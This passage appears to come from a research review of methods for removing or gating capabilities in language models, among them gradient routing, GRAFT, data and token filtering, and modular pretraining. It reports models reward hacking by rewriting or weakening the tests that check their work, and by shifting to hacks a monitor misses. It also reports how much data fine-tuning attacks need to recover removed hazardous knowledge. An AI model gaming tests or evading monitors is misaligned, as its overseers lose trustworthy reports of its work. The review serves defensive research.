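θ_R ← θ_R − η · m(x) · ∇_R L(x)

where m(x) is 0 if the developer has flagged the example as unwanted and 1 otherwise. Both sets take part in the model's predictions, but flagged examples change only θ_F. After training, the developer sets θ_F to zero.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a small language model trained on children's stories. They labelled the stories that mentioned trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the total. After the deletion, they retrained the model on 64 such stories to see how much of the removed ability returned. When every tree story was labelled, filtering, which means training a model without the labelled stories, resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did only about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity, after they adjusted for the general damage gradient routing caused. When some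 labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering.

They call the likely reason absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features for trees in θ_F, and those features also help predict the unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for θ_R to correct. They saw the same effect in another model when they routed a single word, "California", to one coordinate of the residual stream, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became aligned with it.

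The deletion can also badly damage the model's performance on ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to chosen parameters in a model of 0.7 billion parameters. Removing those parameters raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary text by 1.94, so they had to repair the model with a little more training. They then retrained it on two virology examples. The virology loss stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text, so the removal partly survived a very small attack.

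### GRAFT

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning finished models. Its method, GRAFT, freezes the original weights and adds a retain adapter and a forget adapter to every feedforward layer. GRAFT is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward while defeating the purpose of the task, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its work. A monitor flags some of these answers during training, but penalising the flagged answers makes training favour the hacks that the monitor misses.

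GRAFT leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor only to direct the updates. If U is the set of unflagged answers, F the set of flagged ones, and g the gradient from each answer, the two adapters receive

retain: Σ_U g

forget: Σ_U g + 2 · Σ_F g

The factor of 2 makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a penalty. Ward and colleagues also run some training with the retain adapter alone, so that the model still works after they delete the forget adapter.

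In the arithmetic task used to test GRAFT, Qwen3-8B had to return both a solution and the test for it. The monitor could detect only one hack, which was replacing the test with one that always passes. Penalising this taught the model to remove a rule from the test instead, which it did in about 26% of its answers. Under GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers, but after the deletion the rate of all hacks was 1.6%, below the 4.7% at the start of training. With the same two adapters but no routing, about 22% of answers were still hacks after the deletion.

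Deleting an adapter can remove only what fine-tuning put there, but an experiment on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 suggests that GRAFT also suppresses behaviour the original model already had. Half of the training examples were reward hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those hacks. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the original model cheated on about 30% of 99 coding tasks and the GRAFT model cheated on none. The original weights had not changed, so they must still have contained the ability to cheat. The retain adapter had presumably learned to work honestly even when told not to. Fine-tuning might undo this suppression, as it does other suppression. The result comes from a single training run.

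### GRAFT and NIP on the same tasks

GRAFT is the parameter-deleting method that Africa and Holmes compared with NIP in the experiments described earlier. They flagged every reckless example, so reckless examples updated only the forget branch, while sensible examples updated both branches. With the forget branch attached, the sports models scored about 0.87 for danger without any prompt. Deleting the branch lowered their scores to between 0.08 and 0.11.

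| GRAFT / NIP | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable dangerous answers under the best searched prompt, sports | 2.5% / 4% | 1.5% / 70.5% | 2% / 41.5% |
| Answers with history, sports | 89% / 98.5% | 13% / 89% | 76% / 49% |
| Answers with history, finance | 85% / 98.5% | 8% / 75% | 94% / 27% |

GRAFT resisted the prompts from the gradient search on every model, including prompts found on the GRAFT models themselves. The same search raised the base models' rate to 19.5%, so the sensible examples probably made the GRAFT models more resistant than they were before fine-tuning.

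Everything the model learned from the reckless answers, including their history, went into the branch that the developer deleted, so the retain branch could learn history only from the sensible half of the data. On Gemma, it learned hardly any. The Gemma models were also less coherent after GRAFT, with 69% of finance answers rated coherent, compared with 89% after NIP. Coding showed a similar trade-off. When asked to hard-code answers, Gemma did so 2% of the time after GRAFT and 74% after NIP, but it wrote correct code only 32% of the time after GRAFT, compared with 63% after NIP.

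GRAFT also failed in 3 of 17 combinations of task and model, while NIP never did. On Qwen's coding task, every run diverged. On Qwen's sycophancy task, deleting the forget branch did not make the model less sycophantic, so the branch had not captured the behaviour. On the harassment task, Gemma wrote nonsense after the deletion.

The comparison probably makes GRAFT look somewhat worse than it is. Every Gemma run diverged at the learning rate that Ward and colleagues recommend, and Africa and Holmes adjusted only the learning rate, so better tuning might have saved more of the history. They also gave GRAFT perfect labels, although its main advantage is tolerating missing labels.

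Deleting parameters doesn't help if the remaining ones have also learned the trait. An inoculation adapter is a frozen adapter that the developer uses in place of the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning and removes afterwards. The remaining parameters still learn from the reckless examples. On Gemma's sports model, typing the English label then made 44% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 39% for a model without inoculation. Gemma mentioned history in only 6% of its answers.

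Africa and Holmes attacked GRAFT only with prompts. The best evidence on fine-tuning attacks comes from models whose developers used gradient routing or filtering during pretraining.

### How much text it takes to relearn a subject

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models (254 million parameters) on Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them. Their version of gradient routing reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units in each block for biology. They also switched those parts off while training on some of the other text, so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them.

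Then they simulated an attacker who has the weights and plenty of biology text by fine-tuning each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so we can express what the attacker needs as a share of what the original training used.

| Method | Biology tokens needed | Share of the biology in pretraining |
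|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | 62% |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million | 67% |
| Gradient routing | 92 million | 67% |

Even the filtered models needed less biology text to relearn the subject than the original training had used, because they could already read English and had picked up some biology from other articles. But relearning took about seven times as much training as it did after ordinary unlearning.

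Gradient routing had a drawback here too, because the model needed 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. Some of its resistance may also come from the model being slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at much the same rate towards the end.

The benefit of routing is clearest when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter with the same missing labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

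### Filtering at larger scale

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to select which of those to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

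The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The attack was large for fine-tuning but small compared with the original training on 550 billion tokens. The keyword list removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage. If those documents were of average length, they contained roughly 42 billion tokens, 140 times as many as the attack used. Much of that text was probably harmless, since the classifier cleared almost half of the suspicious documents in a later stage of training. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much training full recovery would take compared with learning the subject from scratch.

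Filtering whole documents is crude. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English pages. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either skipped the loss on those tokens during training or skipped the loss and also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

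The largest model (1.8 billion parameters), trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead reduced the equivalent compute only about 30-fold. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

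The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model faces a much smaller obstacle. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, close to the factor of seven on Wikipedia.

The developer of the sports model could borrow the idea by skipping the training loss on reckless sentences and keeping it on historical ones. This would preserve the history that GRAFT loses, provided reckless advice and history rarely appear in the same sentence, but it would not remove the base model's existing ability to write reckless advice.

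Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the missing information in context, as a search tool might, the models could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the information. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient routing to have the same weakness.

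### Hardening a model that already has the knowledge

Filtering and routing have to happen during training. A developer with a finished model could unlearn the knowledge and then distil the result, which means training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model, the student, minimises

L = E[Σ p_T(y | x) · log(p_T(y | x) / p_S(y | x))]

where p_T is the unlearned teacher's probability for the next token y after text x, p_S is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two agree. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect its predictions gives the student nothing to imitate. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment by a different Lee and colleagues from the group behind Token Inoculation, in which a student trained this way matched a model trained only on harmless data. If the match extends to relearning, an attacker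 with the weights would need about as much data as against a filtered model. The developer pays by training a second model from scratch, and the student also copies any damage that unlearning did to the teacher's other abilities.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make the existing model withstand attack, without needing a second one. The best-known method, TAR, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Che and colleagues and, separately, Qi and colleagues (2024) later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities, so O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison. TAR also takes a lot of compute to run.

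O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, alone and with latent adversarial training, in which the simulated attacker disturbs the model's internal activity rather than its weights. Data filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards. The 2026 defences discussed earlier do better than plain unlearning, but their results vary with the task and the method they build on. Some simulate whole fine-tuning runs, while others target parts of the model's activity that relearning reverses slowly.

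### When the developer wants to keep the knowledge

All of these methods are meant for developers who want the knowledge gone. But a developer may want to offer vetted researchers the knowledge needed to make a vaccine, which overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Africa and Holmes see this as a reason to hide a dual-use skill instead of deleting it, and they recommend NIP where keeping the useful behaviour matters more than containing the harmful one.

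Lee and colleagues, who hid hazardous biology behind a token, argue that removal also makes a model worse at refusing. When the models had to write out their answers, their model refused 88% of hazardous questions, while a model unlearned with RMU refused almost none and mostly answered incorrectly. A wrong answer can still help an attacker, and judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 6.9% for the token model. On ordinary virology, the token model also gave more correct answers (29.5% against 24.7%), although it refused 30% of those harmless questions. These results hold only while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

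Rathi and Radford's results count against the claim that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it well. Their token-filtered models generalised better from refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered model did. This may be compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, because Lee and colleagues damaged or suppressed knowledge that a model already had, while Rathi and Radford's models had never acquired it. A model may easily recognise a subject as unfamiliar if it never learned it.

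A developer may not have to choose between hiding and deleting. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to train one model with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of each feedforward layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m₅ · E₅(h_in)

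where E₁ is the shared core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 if not. Four switches give 16 combinations, all from one training run. Training a separate filtered model for even the five combinations that the researchers compared would have cost five times as much.

They measured the result by the share of standard training compute an ordinary model would need to predict a subject equally well. With modules switched on or off, the model roughly matched separately filtered models, both on subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lack. When only half of the training text had labels, the figure for withheld subjects was 60% with modules and 85% with filtering (lower is better). The low-rank adapters, trained on top of a filtered model, worked equally well with complete labels but usually performed worse when several were active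 together.

Switching a module off also resisted light fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. The attacker in this test had about half a million tokens on the missing subject, roughly 1% of what the model had seen in training. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the subject even from filtered models.

With the modules, a company could run the full model on its own servers for approved laboratories and publish the same model without the virology module. Someone who downloaded the public version would have to train it on virology again, whereas someone who downloaded the sports model would only have to find a replacement for ⟨z⟩ or fine-tune the adapter, which still encodes the reckless behavior. Neither design would help if someone stole the complete model from the company.

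This protection takes much more work than deleting a token. The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining, label at least part of the text, and run a slightly larger model. Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. If that training included questions about virology, it could teach the shared core some virology that switching off the module would not remove.
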